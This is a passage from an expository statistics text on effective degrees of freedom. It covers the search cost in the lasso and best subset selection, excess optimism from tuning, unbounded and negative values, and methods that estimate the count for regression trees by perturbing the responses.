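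Zou and colleagues also checked the result by simulation. They took 64 features from a diabetes study and generated 20,000 sets of responses from a model fitted to the real responses. The average number of nonzero coefficients agreed with the summed covariances to within simulation error. The expected number depends on the unknown signal, but the number in a single fit is an unbiased estimate of it. An analyst can therefore use that number directly in Mallows's penalty. Doing so on the original data led to a lasso model with 15 of the 64 features.

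The result requires a fixed λ. An analyst might instead lower λ and take the last model with exactly k features, which makes λ depend on the responses. In the same simulated setting, the degrees of freedom then differed from k for some values of k, though by no more than about 0.8. The count also applies only to fixed-X error, and the lasso's random-X degrees of freedom can differ.

### Counting the jump at the threshold

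The ordinary derivative gives the wrong answer for hard thresholding. It is 1 for a kept coefficient and 0 for the others, as in soft thresholding, so Stein's form again gives 4.6 in the example. The missing 21.6 comes from the fitted coefficient's jumps, from −2 to 0 as zⱼ passes −2 and from 0 to 2 as zⱼ passes 2.

Tibshirani extended Stein's formula to include such jumps. Let Z be a standard normal variable with density φ, and let g be a function that is smooth except for jumps at δ₁, …, δₘ. The proof of Stein's formula by integration by parts still works on each interval between jumps, but it leaves the value of gφ at the ends of the interval. At a jump, the values from the two sides do not cancel. Collecting them gives

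E[Z g(Z)] = E[g′(Z)] + Σₖ φ(δₖ)[g(δₖ+) − g(δₖ−)]

where g(δₖ+) and g(δₖ−) are the values of g just above and just below the jump. Each jump counts in proportion to its height and to the density of Z at that point. In the earlier example of a fitted value that steps from 0 to 1 at zero, the jump contributes φ(0) = 0.40, which is the whole covariance.

Applied to hard thresholding, the extended formula gives

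df = E[number kept] + (t/σ) Σⱼ [φ((t − μⱼ)/σ) + φ((t + μⱼ)/σ)]

In the example, the density at 2 is 0.054, so a jump of height 2 contributes 0.108. Each of the 100 coefficients has two jumps, so the jumps contribute 21.6 in total.

Tibshirani calls the sum over jumps the search degrees of freedom. For any regression procedure that selects variables, the search degrees of freedom are the effective degrees of freedom of selecting variables and then refitting them by least squares, minus the expected number of variables selected (or of linearly independent ones, if some are redundant).

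With orthonormal features, refitting the lasso's selected variables turns soft thresholding into hard thresholding at the same threshold. Searching for variables therefore adds as many effective parameters to the lasso as to best subset selection when both keep the same number of variables on average. In the example, the search adds 21.6 to each, but the lasso's shrinkage lowers its total by the same amount.

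### When the search is expensive

How many degrees of freedom the search adds depends on how tall the jumps are and how often the responses fall near them. With 100 orthonormal features, no signal and σ = 1, the search adds 200tφ(t) degrees of freedom at threshold t. Raising the threshold makes each jump taller, but fewer coefficients fall near it. The search adds the most at t = 1, where it contributes 48 degrees of freedom and the procedure keeps 31.7 variables on average. Tibshirani calls the location of this peak slightly counterintuitive, since there are more subsets of 50 variables than of any other size.

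When the signal is strong, the search can add almost no degrees of freedom. Suppose 10 of the 100 coefficients have a true value of 8 and the rest are zero. With a threshold of 4.5, best subset selection finds the same 10 variables in nearly every sample, and the search adds only about 0.05 degrees of freedom. With a threshold of 8, it keeps about five of the 10, and the noise determines which. The search then adds 32 degrees of freedom, although the selected model is half the size. If all 100 coefficients have a true value of 8, best subset selection with a threshold of 8 keeps 50 variables on average and uses about 369 degrees of freedom, more than the number of coefficients.

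These results hold for a fixed λ. If an analyst instead fixes the number of variables k and takes the best subset of that size, the threshold varies with the responses. Tibshirani cites a result of Ye's for this procedure, again with orthogonal features and no signal. The effective degrees of freedom are the expected sum of the k largest squared coefficients, divided by σ². With 100 features and k = 1, the selected model has one coefficient but about 7.7 effective degrees of freedom.

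With correlated features, the jumps are harder to locate. Mikkelsen and Hansen (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom for Piecewise Lipschitz Estimators*, divide the space of response vectors into regions within which the selected variables stay the same. The fit can jump only where the responses cross from one region into another. The search degrees of freedom are an integral over these boundaries of the jump's perpendicular component, weighted by the density of the responses there. For best subset selection, the fitted values always jump in the direction in which the responses cross the boundary. Tibshirani and Rosset point out that the search degrees of freedom therefore cannot be negative for any set of features, which Tibshirani had proved only for orthogonal features.

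The boundary integral is difficult to compute, but Mikkelsen and Hansen found a shortcut for the procedure that selects variables with the lasso and then refits them by least squares. Let N(λ) be the expected number of linearly independent variables that the lasso selects. Then, for any set of features,

df = N(λ) − λN′(λ)

The extra degrees of freedom from searching therefore equal the rate at which the expected number of selected variables falls as log λ rises. In the example with 100 noise variables, this rate is 21.6 at λ = 2, as before. To estimate it from a single data set, Mikkelsen and Hansen compute the lasso fit over a range of penalties, smooth the steps in the number of selected variables, and take the slope. In their simulations, the resulting error estimate had a smaller mean squared error than cross-validation. The expected number of variables always fell there as λ rose, but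 Mikkelsen and Hansen could not prove that it must, so the extra degrees of freedom from searching could conceivably be negative for this two-step procedure.

When the features are correlated, searching for variables no longer adds the same number of effective parameters to the lasso as to best subset selection. In simulations with 30 observations and 16 features, Tibshirani found that searching usually added fewer to the lasso. The exceptions were mainly small models fitted when every feature had a true effect, where searching could add about as many to the lasso as to best subset selection.

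### The cost of choosing the penalty

Analysts usually choose the λ with the smallest estimated error, and this estimate tends to be too low. Tibshirani and Rosset measure the bias in degrees of freedom. They take the effective degrees of freedom of the whole procedure, including the tuning, and subtract the average number that the formula gives at the chosen λ. Multiplying this difference, called the excess degrees of freedom, by 2σ²/n gives the excess optimism, which is the average amount by which the smallest estimate falls below the true fixed-X error.

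The excess optimism is also an upper bound on how much the tuned procedure's true error exceeds the error of the best fixed setting. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed setting, so the expected value of the smallest estimate is no higher than the error of the best fixed setting. The true error of the tuned procedure is this expected value plus the excess optimism.

The excess is small when the analyst tunes only a single, uniform amount of shrinkage. Suppose each fitted value is cyᵢ, with the same multiplier c between 0 and 1 for every response. For a fixed c, the effective degrees of freedom are nc. The estimated error is smallest at c = 1 − nσ²/‖y‖², or at c = 0 if this is negative. With Gaussian noise, Stein's formula applies to the tuned fit because c changes continuously with the responses. When c is positive, differentiating each cyᵢ and summing gives

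nc + 2(1 − c)

The second term is the cost of tuning, and it is never more than 2, however many observations there are.

Tuning by selecting variables can lead to a much larger excess in degrees of freedom, depending on which models the analyst compares. When two nested models differ by one variable, that variable can be made orthogonal to the others and scaled to length 1. Mallows's criterion then selects the larger model if the variable's squared coefficient exceeds 2σ², which is hard thresholding at σ√2. Tibshirani and Rosset obtain an excess of 0.415 degrees of freedom if there is no signal, and at most about 0.575 for any signal. For a longer sequence of nested models, they prove that the excess stays below 10 if there is no signal, however many models the sequence contains.

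If the analyst uses Mallows's criterion to compare all subsets of p orthonormal noise variables, it applies the same threshold to every coefficient, and the degrees of freedom exceed the average number of selected variables by 0.415p. With 100 variables, it selects 15.7 on average but uses 57 degrees of freedom. Tibshirani and Rosset note that Leo Breiman had obtained nearly the same excess, 0.42p, from a rough calculation in 1992. Mikkelsen and Hansen recount that Breiman called using such criteria without adjusting for the selection "a quiet scandal in the statistical community".

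Tuning the lasso can also add degrees of freedom. Tibshirani and Rosset prove that this excess is never negative for soft thresholding when the threshold minimises the estimated error. If the number of nonzero coefficients at the chosen threshold is a biased estimate of the tuned procedure's degrees of freedom, it is therefore biased downward. In simulations with between 10 and 5,000 observations, the excess grew roughly in proportion to log n. They also prove an upper bound of 0.484n when there is no signal, but consider it very loose.

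*Excess Optimism* leaves the excess degrees of freedom for ridge regression undetermined. The estimated error may have several local minima as a function of λ. A small change in the responses can then move the lowest point from one minimum to another, so the tuned fit may jump. *A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"* (2021) corrects an error in the original analysis of the excess degrees of freedom and derives new guarantees for linear smoothers tuned by minimizing the estimated error. The original paper's main conclusions about selecting among subsets still hold.

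The excess can also be estimated by simulation. Tibshirani and Rosset add fresh noise to the tuned fit to generate new sets of responses, then repeat the tuning and fitting on each set. The estimated excess is the degrees of freedom calculated from the covariances minus the average number reported at the chosen settings. In simulations of uniform shrinkage with a signal present and as many unknown means as observations, the estimates of both quantities were far too low, but their errors largely cancelled, so the estimated excess was reasonably accurate.

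## Choosing one of two variables: how the number can exceed the parameter count

In the earlier example with 100 strong effects, best subset selection used about 369 effective degrees of freedom, although it had only 100 coefficients to choose from. The effective number can exceed the number of coefficients even when there are only two. In *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, Lucas Janson, Will Fithian and Trevor Hastie consider two observations and two features, each of which affects only one observation. Least squares on both features reproduces both responses and has two degrees of freedom. A smaller model keeps only the feature that gives the better fit. It exactly fits the response with the larger absolute value and predicts zero for the other.

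Janson and colleagues describe as intuitive but wrong the argument that this model has between one and two degrees of freedom. According to that argument, using the data to choose the feature should raise the number above one, but the model should stay below two because it is more restricted than the full regression.

### Computing the number

Let the noise be Gaussian with σ = 1. The covariance of yᵢ and ŷᵢ is the average of εᵢŷᵢ, so the effective degrees of freedom are the average of ε₁ŷ₁ + ε₂ŷ₂. One term is always zero because one fitted value is zero.

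If both means are 0, the other term is the square of the larger response, so

df = E[max(y₁², y₂²)]

The larger of the two squares is their average plus half their absolute difference. The average has expectation 1. The difference is (y₁ − y₂)(y₁ + y₂), a product of two independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 2. Each factor has an expected absolute value of 2/√π, so the absolute difference has expectation 4/π, and half of that is 2/π. The expected value of the larger square is therefore 1 + 2/π, or about 1.64.

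Now let both means equal a large number a. Both responses are then almost certainly positive, and the model keeps the one with the larger noise. If M is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂, the kept fitted value is a + M, and

df ≈ E[M(a + M)] = a/√π + 1

because M has mean 1/√π, about 0.564, and mean square 1. For a = 10 this gives 6.6. The number grows without bound as a increases, although there are only two observations and two coefficients. Janson and colleagues simulated the case a = 10,000 and estimated 5,630 degrees of freedom, with a standard error of 26. The formula gives 5,643.

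The result depends on the means. If they are 10 and 0, the model keeps the first response in almost every sample and has about one degree of freedom.

### How a tiny change moves the fit

Suppose the responses are 10.01 and 9.99, so the fitted values are 10.01 and 0. If the first response falls by 0.02 and the second rises by 0.02, the fitted values become 0 and 10.01, a change of about 10 in each.

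Hansen and Sokol (2014), in *Degrees of freedom for nonlinear least squares estimation*, separate these jumps from the smooth part of the fit. Away from the jumps, the kept fitted value changes one for one with its response and the other stays at zero, so the slopes always add up to 1. The rest of the effective number of parameters comes from the jumps, which occur on the two lines where the responses have equal absolute values. As in the formula for hard thresholding, a jump contributes its height times the density of the responses at that point. With a = 10, the fit jumps a distance of about 14.1 and the density across the line is 0.399. Their product is 5.6, and adding the 1 from the slopes gives 6.6.

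Adding up the jumps along both lines gives a formula for every a:

df = 1 + (2/π)e^(−a²) + (a/√π)erf(a)

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 at a = 0 to nearly 1 at a = 2. The number passes 2 when a is about 1.74, so the means need not be extreme.

An estimate of the effective number of parameters based on slopes alone leaves out the jumps. Hansen and Sokol simulated 150 observations from a system of linear differential equations with 100 possible parameters, and added parameters one at a time in a stepwise search. Models with about 28 parameters had the lowest true error, but using the slope-based estimate led to choosing about 37. The same kind of estimate had almost no bias when the fit instead limited the sum of the absolute parameter values.

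### The optimism behind the 6.6

The excess degrees of freedom correspond to a real gap between training and prediction error. With both means equal to 10, the errors per observation are:

| | Larger response only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| Expected training error | 44.9 | 0 |
| Expected fixed-X error | 51.5 | 2 |
| Optimism | 6.6 | 2 |
| Effective degrees of freedom | 6.6 | 2 |

With two observations and σ = 1, the optimism happens to equal the degrees of freedom. Most of the gap comes from the response that the model drops. The model predicts zero there, so its squared error is the square of the response. Because the model always drops the smaller response, that squared error averages 89.7 in training, compared with 101 for a fresh response at the same input. A penalty based on two parameters would give an estimated error of 46.9 instead of 51.5.

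### Unbounded for every non-convex set

Many fitting procedures choose the point closest to the responses within a fixed set of allowed fitted values. In the example, this set is the two coordinate axes. It is not convex, because the line segment between nonzero points on different axes lies outside the set except at its endpoints. Janson and colleagues prove that for any closed set that is not convex, there is a mean of the responses at which the effective degrees of freedom grow without bound as the noise shrinks.

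The proof relies on a classical theorem that, for such a set, some point outside it has at least two nearest points in the set. If the true mean is at that point, even very small noise determines which of the nearest points the fit lands near. The responses move by about σ, while the fitted values move by a distance d that does not shrink with σ. The covariance is therefore roughly proportional to σd, and dividing by σ² leaves d/σ.

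The optimism itself does not grow in this limit. In the two-variable example, the degrees of freedom depend only on the ratio a/σ, so means of 1 with σ = 0.1 also give 6.6. The optimism is then only 0.066, compared with 0.02 for least squares on both features. The degrees of freedom diverge because they measure optimism relative to that of least squares, which falls even faster.

A model can have many degrees of freedom even if it has no coefficients to adjust. *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?* (Kaufman and Rosset, 2013) gives an example of a response with mean 0 and noise with standard deviation 0.1. Copying the response uses one degree of freedom, while rounding it to −1 or 1, whichever is closer, uses about eight.

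The number can also exceed the parameter count when the fit does not jump along a whole line. Hansen and Sokol consider two responses with mean zero and a model that allows only points on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The model's only parameter is an angle. The fit is smooth everywhere except at the centre, but near the centre a small change in the responses can change the angle a lot. With σ = 1 the model has 1.25 degrees of freedom, and the same calculation with σ = 0.1 gives 12.5.

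### When more restriction gives more degrees of freedom

To see whether the effect arises in ordinary regression, Janson and colleagues simulated 50 observations with 15 independent normal features, all of which affected the response. Best subset selection and forward stepwise selection, which adds one feature at a time, both had more than 15 degrees of freedom at several subset sizes below 15. With all 15 features, both have exactly 15. The researchers conclude that the effect can occur in ordinary data sets. However, they tried a few designs before finding one with a pronounced effect, and the signal's standard deviation was seven times that of the noise. The simulation therefore shows that the effect can occur without specially constructed features, but it doesn't show how common the effect is.

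Kaufman and Rosset prove that, with Gaussian noise, limiting a linear regression to a convex set of fits never gives it more degrees of freedom than the unrestricted regression on the same features. Projecting the responses onto the space of all linear fits, and then onto the convex set, gives the restricted fit. The second projection never increases the distance between two points, so it cannot make the fit more sensitive to the responses. The result covers the lasso and ridge regression when the analyst sets a limit on the size of the coefficients. For linear smoothers with a symmetric matrix, including ridge regression with a fixed penalty, they also prove that the degrees of freedom never rise as the restriction tightens.

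Projecting onto a convex set can give less optimism than projecting onto a smaller convex set inside it. In Kaufman and Rosset's simplest example, the first response is uniform between −1 and 1, and the second is always 2. The smaller set is the horizontal segment from −1 to 1, and the larger set is the disc of radius 1 around the origin. Projecting onto the segment copies the first response, which gives an optimism of 0.33. Projecting onto the disc pulls the data towards the centre and roughly halves the first response, so the optimism is 0.16. In simulations, the smaller set still had more optimism when the noise was Gaussian.

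The lasso can behave in the same way. Kaufman and Rosset constructed a regression with 1,001 observations and three features in which the lasso had more degrees of freedom at a penalty of 0.5 than at 0.1. This can happen because the lasso's degrees of freedom equal the expected number of selected features, and lowering the penalty can remove a feature as well as add one. The larger penalty gives both more degrees of freedom and a higher training error, so it must predict worse at the training inputs. The example also settles a point that Mikkelsen and Hansen left open, because their formula implies that refitting the selected features by least squares has a negative search cost at some penalties in this regression.

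For ridge regression with a limit on the coefficients, the counterexample needed noise of unequal variance, and Kaufman and Rosset call it more contrived. But they first found the effect by chance, while working on isotonic regression, which requires predictions to rise with the features. Their algorithm splits the data into more and more blocks, so stopping it early should give a simpler model. In simulations with 256 observations, some of these simpler models had more degrees of freedom than later models with more blocks.

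### Negative values in partial least squares

Hansen and Sokol prove that neither the slopes nor the jumps can contribute a negative amount to the degrees of freedom of a least-squares fit to a fixed set, so the total can never be negative. Partial least squares combines the features into a few new variables, called directions, and regresses the responses on them. It is not a least-squares fit to a fixed set, because it also uses the responses to construct the directions.

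Krämer and Sugiyama (2010), in *The Degrees of Freedom of Partial Least Squares Regression*, derived an unbiased estimate of the effective number of parameters for partial least squares and found that it typically exceeds the number of directions. Paolo Foschi, in *The Geometry of PLS Shrinkages*, disproved the conjecture that it always does and found that the effective number can be negative.

One of Foschi's examples has five moderately correlated features and three directions. The calculation uses the principal axes of the features, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the features vary along them. Suppose the responses have no component along the second and third axes. Three directions are then enough to reproduce the other three components exactly, and each of these has a slope of 1. If the second component now rises slightly from zero, its fitted value moves 8.41 times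 as far in the opposite direction. The third component has a slope of 0.22. The sum of the slopes is

3 − 8.41 + 0.22 = −5.19

The slope is large and negative because partial least squares multiplies the component along each axis by the same polynomial, evaluated at the variance along that axis. With three directions the polynomial is a cubic. It must equal 0 at zero and 1 at 0.18, 0.24 and 3.19, the variances of the three axes that the fit reproduces. Between 0.24 and 3.19 it falls far below zero, and the second axis has a variance of 0.98, which is in that range.

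This estimate is for one set of responses, whereas the effective degrees of freedom are an average, so Foschi simulated 20,000 data sets from a less extreme version with Gaussian noise. The average was −0.46, with a standard error of 0.026, and 56 per cent of the individual estimates were negative. By Efron's identity, a negative average means that the training error here is on average slightly higher than the fixed-X error. Foschi reports that Krämer and Sugiyama had also obtained negative values for large models but attributed them to rounding errors. Foschi accepts that the algorithms are numerically unstable but believes that most of those values were genuine.

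### Is it still a measure of complexity?

Janson and colleagues argue that a measure of complexity should at least rise when a method can choose from a larger set of models. They admit that "model complexity" is a rather metaphorical term for arbitrary algorithms. For least squares over a fixed set, though, it has a concrete meaning, because a larger set contains every fit in the smaller one and so always fits the training data at least as closely. By this standard, values of 6.6 for choosing one feature and 2 for using both rank the two models in the wrong order. They conclude that the name "degrees of freedom" is misleading because it suggests the size of a model. Foschi likewise describes the negative and very large values as unrealistic and calls for deeper reflection on the concept.

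The critics do not dispute Efron's identity. Janson and colleagues grant that the effective number of parameters measures optimism by definition, and that estimating optimism is a worthy goal in itself. The identity holds for any predictor, so it is equally exact when the number is 6.6 or −0.46.

Kaufman and Rosset instead conclude from the same kind of example that a tighter restriction does not always regularize more. They keep optimism as the true measure of regularization, so in their lasso example they describe the model with the smaller penalty as the more regularized one. They concede that the VC dimension never falls when the set of models grows, as the critics require of a complexity measure. But the penalties based on it come from worst-case bounds that are often very loose.

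Those who use the number as a measure of complexity must also make concessions. Patil and colleagues interpret a value of 6.6 as matching least squares on 6.6 features, but two observations allow at most two linearly independent features. They extend the least-squares formula beyond its natural range to cover such cases, and their interpretation excludes negative values. Their random-X version cannot exceed n − 1.

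As critics point out, the effective number of parameters does not measure the size of a model. The rule that keeps the larger of two responses has about one degree of freedom when the means are 10 and 0, and 6.6 when both are 10, although the set of possible fits is the same. The difference comes from how well that set suits the signal. When the means are 10 and 0, one variable is enough, and noise has almost no effect on which one the model keeps. When both means are 10, keeping either variable leaves out half the signal, and which one is kept depends only on the noise.

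## A single regression tree: estimating the number by perturbing the responses

A regression tree splits the training data in two at a threshold on one input, such as an age of 40, then keeps splitting the parts the same way. Each final group, called a leaf, predicts the average response of its training points. At each step, the algorithm tries every input and threshold and keeps the split that most reduces the sum of squared residuals. No practical formula gives the exact effective number of parameters of such a tree, so analysts estimate it by refitting the tree to altered responses.

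If the splits were fixed in advance, without using the responses, a tree with M leaves would be a linear smoother that predicts the mean response in each leaf, so it would have M degrees of freedom. When the splits depend on the responses, a small change in the data can move many points to different leaves, and these jumps add to the effective degrees of freedom, as they do in best subset selection. Wang and colleagues define the search cost of a tree as its effective degrees of freedom minus M. Tibshirani's definition doesn't suit a tree because it requires refitting the selected variables by least squares, and a tree is not a linear regression on the inputs it uses.

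### Simulating from a known model

The most direct estimate applies the covariance definition to simulated data:

1. Fix the inputs, and choose the true means and the noise variance σ².
2. Draw m sets of responses by adding fresh noise to the means.
3. Grow a tree on each set and record its fitted values.
4. For each training point, calculate the sample covariance between its m responses and its m fitted values.
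5. Add up the covariances and divide by σ².

Wang and colleagues checked this method on splines with known degrees of freedom. For a spline with exactly 10, the estimates averaged 9.99. They then applied it to trees on 100 observations, without pruning, so that each additional level doubled the number of leaves:

| Depth | Leaves | df with 1 input | df with 5 inputs | df with 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
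| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 11.8 | 18.4 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 19.8 | 30.1 | 35.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 29.0 | 42.1 | 48.5 |

The first split adds one leaf, but it adds 4.7 degrees of freedom with one input and 8.9 with 10 inputs. The first split is the candidate with the largest squared standardised difference between the average responses on its two sides. If the responses are pure noise, which is the default in this simulation method, the degrees of freedom it adds equal the expected value of that largest square. For a split fixed in advance, the expected square would be 1.

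Using the number of leaves as the parameter count in Mallows's penalty underestimates the error, as using the number of selected variables does in best subset selection. When the responses are pure noise with variance 1, the 16-leaf tree with 10 inputs has an expected training error of 0.52 and an expected fixed-X error of 1.48. A penalty for 16 parameters gives an error estimate of only 0.84, which makes the tree look better than predicting zero everywhere, which has an error of 1.

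Simulation can also correct a rule of thumb for counting parameters. Software for multivariate adaptive regression splines usually counts the coefficients and adds two or three parameters for each place where the surface bends. Wang and colleagues found that this total differed from the simulated degrees of freedom, and adjusted the number added per bend until the two matched. In simulations with 200 observations, the adjustment reduced prediction error, especially with many inputs. Choosing the number per bend by cross-validation reduced the error slightly more.

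### Predicting the number from splits, covariates and sample size

Repeating such a simulation for every data set is slow. Spuck and Berger (2026), in *A tool to determine the degrees of freedom in tree-structured varying coefficient models*, offer a formula instead. Their models are linear regressions in which trees allow each coefficient to differ between groups, so that the effect of income, for example, might depend on age. They simulated pure noise for 100 combinations of the number of splits s (1 to 5), the number of covariates p (2 to 10) and the sample size n (100 to 1,000). A regression on the results gave

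df ≈ 2.13 + 2.02s + 1.26p + 0.61ps + 0.00016psn

Because of the product ps, each split adds more effective parameters when there are more covariates to search. Sample size matters mainly in large searches. In simulations with two covariates and one split, the search added 3.4 effective parameters at both 100 and 1,000 observations. With 10 covariates and five splits, the number it added rose from 33.9 to 44.0 over the same increase in sample size.

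The formula explains 95.5 per cent of the variance in the simulated values but can be off by several degrees of freedom. With 10 covariates, five splits and 100 observations, the model has 16 coefficients. The formula gives it 56.1 degrees of freedom, while the simulation gave 49.9. The formula doesn't apply to ordinary regression trees, which predict a constant in each leaf.

Spuck and Berger used the formula in the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each degree of freedom by the logarithm of n. With six covariates, 100 observations and no real splits, counting coefficients gave an average of 4.98 splits out of a possible five, while the formula gave none. When two splits were real, the formula gave only 0.06 on average. Using degrees of freedom simulated from the true model raised this to 1.19, which suggests that the formula's penalty was too high when there was a signal.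 With 1,000 observations, the formula gave the correct two splits every time.

The formula is based on pure noise because, according to Spuck and Berger, Ye found that the degrees of freedom of trees varied little with the signal and argued that they were highest without one. That isn't always true, because fitting a tree can involve the same choice as the two-variable model in the previous section. Suppose there are 100 observations with noise variance 1 and two yes-or-no inputs, with 25 observations for each combination. If neither input matters, a tree with one split has 2.6 degrees of freedom. If each input raises the mean response by 2, the tree has 7.6 degrees of freedom, because which of two equally good splits it uses depends on the noise.

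### Ye's method: perturbing the observed responses

An analyst with real data does not know the true means. Ye's method therefore starts from the observed responses and adds a little more noise to them:

1. Choose a standard deviation τ for the perturbations.
2. Add independent normal noise with this standard deviation to all n responses at once.
3. Refit the tree, repeating the whole search for splits, and record the perturbed responses and the fitted values.
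4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 T times.
5. For each training point, fit a straight line to its T fitted values as a function of its T perturbed responses.
6. Add up the n slopes.

Each slope estimates how much a fitted value changes when its own response changes. Perturbing the other responses also changes that fitted value, but those perturbations are independent of the point's own, so their effect on the slope averages out over many refits.

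Elder used this method on an example of Ye's with 100 observations, two inputs and a true surface that a five-leaf tree can represent exactly. The standard deviation was 0.5 for the noise and 0.25 for the perturbations, and Elder refit the tree 50 times. The estimated degrees of freedom rose by about 3.67 for each additional split. When Elder added eight irrelevant inputs, the rate rose to 4.96. If the final tree used only the two real inputs, an analyst who saw only that tree could not tell that the algorithm had also searched the other eight.

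An alternative is to divide each change in a fitted value by the change in its response, add up these ratios within each refit, and average the sums over refits. Elder found this less robust than fitting a line for each point, and Hauenstein and colleagues found that it converged poorly, probably because some perturbations are close to zero and dividing by them produces huge ratios.

Fitting a line for each point also shows how much each observation contributes to the complexity. In Elder's example with three splits, a few observations accounted for most of the total. With seven splits, which is more than the true surface needs, the contributions were more evenly spread.

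### The size of the perturbation

If τ is too small, the refits may all use the original splits. The slopes in each leaf then sum to 1, so the estimate is close to M. If τ is too large, the added noise hides real structure, and the refits describe a noisier problem than the original one.

The earlier example of a fitted value that jumps from 0 to 1 when its response becomes positive shows both problems. If the response has mean 0 and noise variance 1, the fitted value has 0.40 degrees of freedom. For an observed response y, Ye's method with many refits gives the estimate φ(y/τ)/τ, where φ is the standard normal density. With τ = 0.1, the estimate also averages 0.40 over data sets, but it is below 0.04 in about three-quarters of them and can reach 4.0 when the response is near the jump. With τ = 0.5, the estimate never exceeds 0.80, but its average falls to 0.36. With τ = 2, the average is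 only 0.18.

This bias has an exact form when the noise is Gaussian. The perturbed responses are the true means plus noise of variance σ² + τ², so with many refits the estimate averages to the degrees of freedom the procedure would have at this higher noise level. Elder's rule of thumb, setting τ to half the noise standard deviation, raises the noise variance by a quarter.

Hauenstein and colleagues tried perturbations of one-eighth, one-quarter and one-half of the noise standard deviation on several kinds of model. The size made little difference to the estimate unless they perturbed many responses at once. Larger perturbations consistently lowered the estimate only for boosted trees, which add many small trees together, and the effect was small.

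### The number of refits

Least squares gives a rough guide to how many refits are needed. With p features and T refits, the least-squares estimate has a standard deviation of about √(2p/T). For 10 features, this is 0.6 with 50 refits and 4.5 with one. Trees need more refits because their splits can change from one refit to the next, which adds variability. In Wang and colleagues' simulation of the 16-leaf tree with 10 inputs, a single estimate from 100 fits had a standard deviation of about 1.1.

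Even so, one refit can be enough for a large problem. The random-probe method of Girard and Hutchinson, which estimates the trace of a linear smoother from one refit, also works as an approximation for other procedures. The analyst perturbs the responses with noise of standard deviation τ, multiplies each perturbation by the change in its fitted value, sums the products and divides by τ². For least squares with 1,000 features, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 45, or 4.5 per cent of the true value. *Statistical Model Building, Machine Learning, and the Ah-Ha Moment* recommends care over the size of the perturbation, but describes the method as reasonable even for some fits without derivatives. For a small tree, a single refit is a poor choice, because the result depends heavily on whether that one perturbation changes a split.

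### Efron's parametric bootstrap

Efron's method simulates complete new data sets, using estimates in place of the unknown means and noise variance:

1. Fit a model to the observed responses to obtain estimated means and an estimated noise variance.
2. Draw B new sets of responses from normal distributions with these means and this variance.
3. Apply the full fitting procedure to each set.
4. For each training point, calculate the covariance between its B responses and its B fitted values.
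5. Add up the covariances and divide by the estimated noise variance.

The noise in these simulated data sets is as large as the estimated noise in the original data, so there is no perturbation size to choose, but the result depends on the model that supplies the means. If the means come from the tree being assessed, the simulated data have steps exactly where that tree splits. Refitted trees will tend to find those splits again, so the estimate can understate how many effective parameters the search adds.

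*Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* warns that a wrong resampling model can bias the error estimate downward. One remedy is to simulate responses using means from a larger model than the one under study, which reduces the bias but makes the estimate more variable. For example, an analyst can assess a fourth-degree polynomial by simulating from a sixth-degree fit.

### The noise variance

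An analyst using Ye's method needs a rough value of σ² to choose τ and an accurate one to turn the degrees of freedom into a penalty, even though the method does not divide by σ². The bootstrap needs σ² to generate the new responses. Estimating σ² from the residuals of a searched tree can underestimate it. In the pure-noise example with 16 leaves and 10 inputs, the expected residual sum of squares is 51.5. Dividing by 100 − 16 = 84 gives a noise variance of 0.61, although the true value is 1. Dividing by 100 − 48.5 = 51.5 gives the true value, but 48.5 is the degrees of freedom that the analyst is trying to find.

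### Yes-or-no outcomes

The only way to perturb a yes-or-no response is to flip it, so an analyst cannot add a small amount of noise, and flipping many responses at once destroys the signal. Hauenstein and colleagues flipped a random subset in each refit and found that the estimate depended on the size of the subset. The estimate varied by a factor of two for neural networks and for generalized additive models, which add together smooth curves. Flipping also changes the overall share of yes responses. *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (2026) keeps the number of flips per refit far below n, then adds up the slopes as in Ye's method.

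Efron's bootstrap avoids flipping by drawing new responses from the estimated probabilities. If the measure of error is deviance, which is based on the log-likelihood, the relevant covariance is between each response and the log-odds of its predicted probability. In the simulation based on 200 transplant patients, Efron used 400 sets of new responses for each estimate. The bootstrap estimate of total error had a root-mean-square error of 34.8, compared with 48.8 for cross-validation and 54.2 for the uncorrected training error. However, the bootstrap had an advantage because its resampling model had the same form as the model that generated the data.

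### A comparison with cross-validation

Hauenstein and colleagues wanted to use Akaike's criterion for machine-learning models, whose parameters they could not usefully count. In 2016 they compared Ye's method with a measure based on cross-validation. Akaike's penalty estimates how much better a model fits its training data than new data, on the log-likelihood scale. The drop in log-likelihood from the training data to cross-validation is therefore another estimate of the effective number of parameters. The two methods gave these averages for 250 simulated observations with Gaussian noise:

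| Model | Perturbation | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with 15 coefficients | 15.1 | 16.7 |
| Generalized additive model | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| Neural network | 58.7 | 69.4 |
| Boosted trees | 38.5 | 45.1 |
| Random forest | −0.04 | 2.8 |

Perturbation and cross-validation rank the models in the same order here, but they did not in a simulation with yes-or-no outcomes. Hauenstein and colleagues prefer cross-validation, partly because it doesn't require choosing how many responses to perturb. They argue that the correct value is unknown, so neither method can be shown to be more accurate. But for logistic regression, the number of coefficients is a reasonable benchmark, and perturbation came closer to it. For a model with eight coefficients, fitted to 12,722 records of where red foxes live, perturbation gave an estimate of 7.9 and cross-validation gave 37.4.

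They also object that perturbation takes more computation. Both estimates had stabilised after averaging 100 runs, which took 25,000 model fits for perturbation and 1,000 for cross-validation. But this comparison uses the same number of runs for both methods, and a perturbation run is more precise. For the linear regression in the table, the standard deviations were 0.30 for perturbation and 1.97 for cross-validation. If these describe single runs, cross-validation would need about 43 runs, or 430 fits, to match the precision of one perturbation run of 250 fits.

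Hauenstein and colleagues were so surprised by the near-zero value for the random forest, which averages many randomised trees, that two of them programmed the calculation independently to rule out an error. They attribute the value to the forest's own randomness, which makes predictions vary even when the data stay the same. But independent randomness should make the slopes noisier without pulling their average to zero. The default setting in the R package they used may be a better explanation. It predicts each training point using only the trees grown without that point. A response then has almost no influence on its own prediction, and the second method also has little gap between training and cross-validation to detect.

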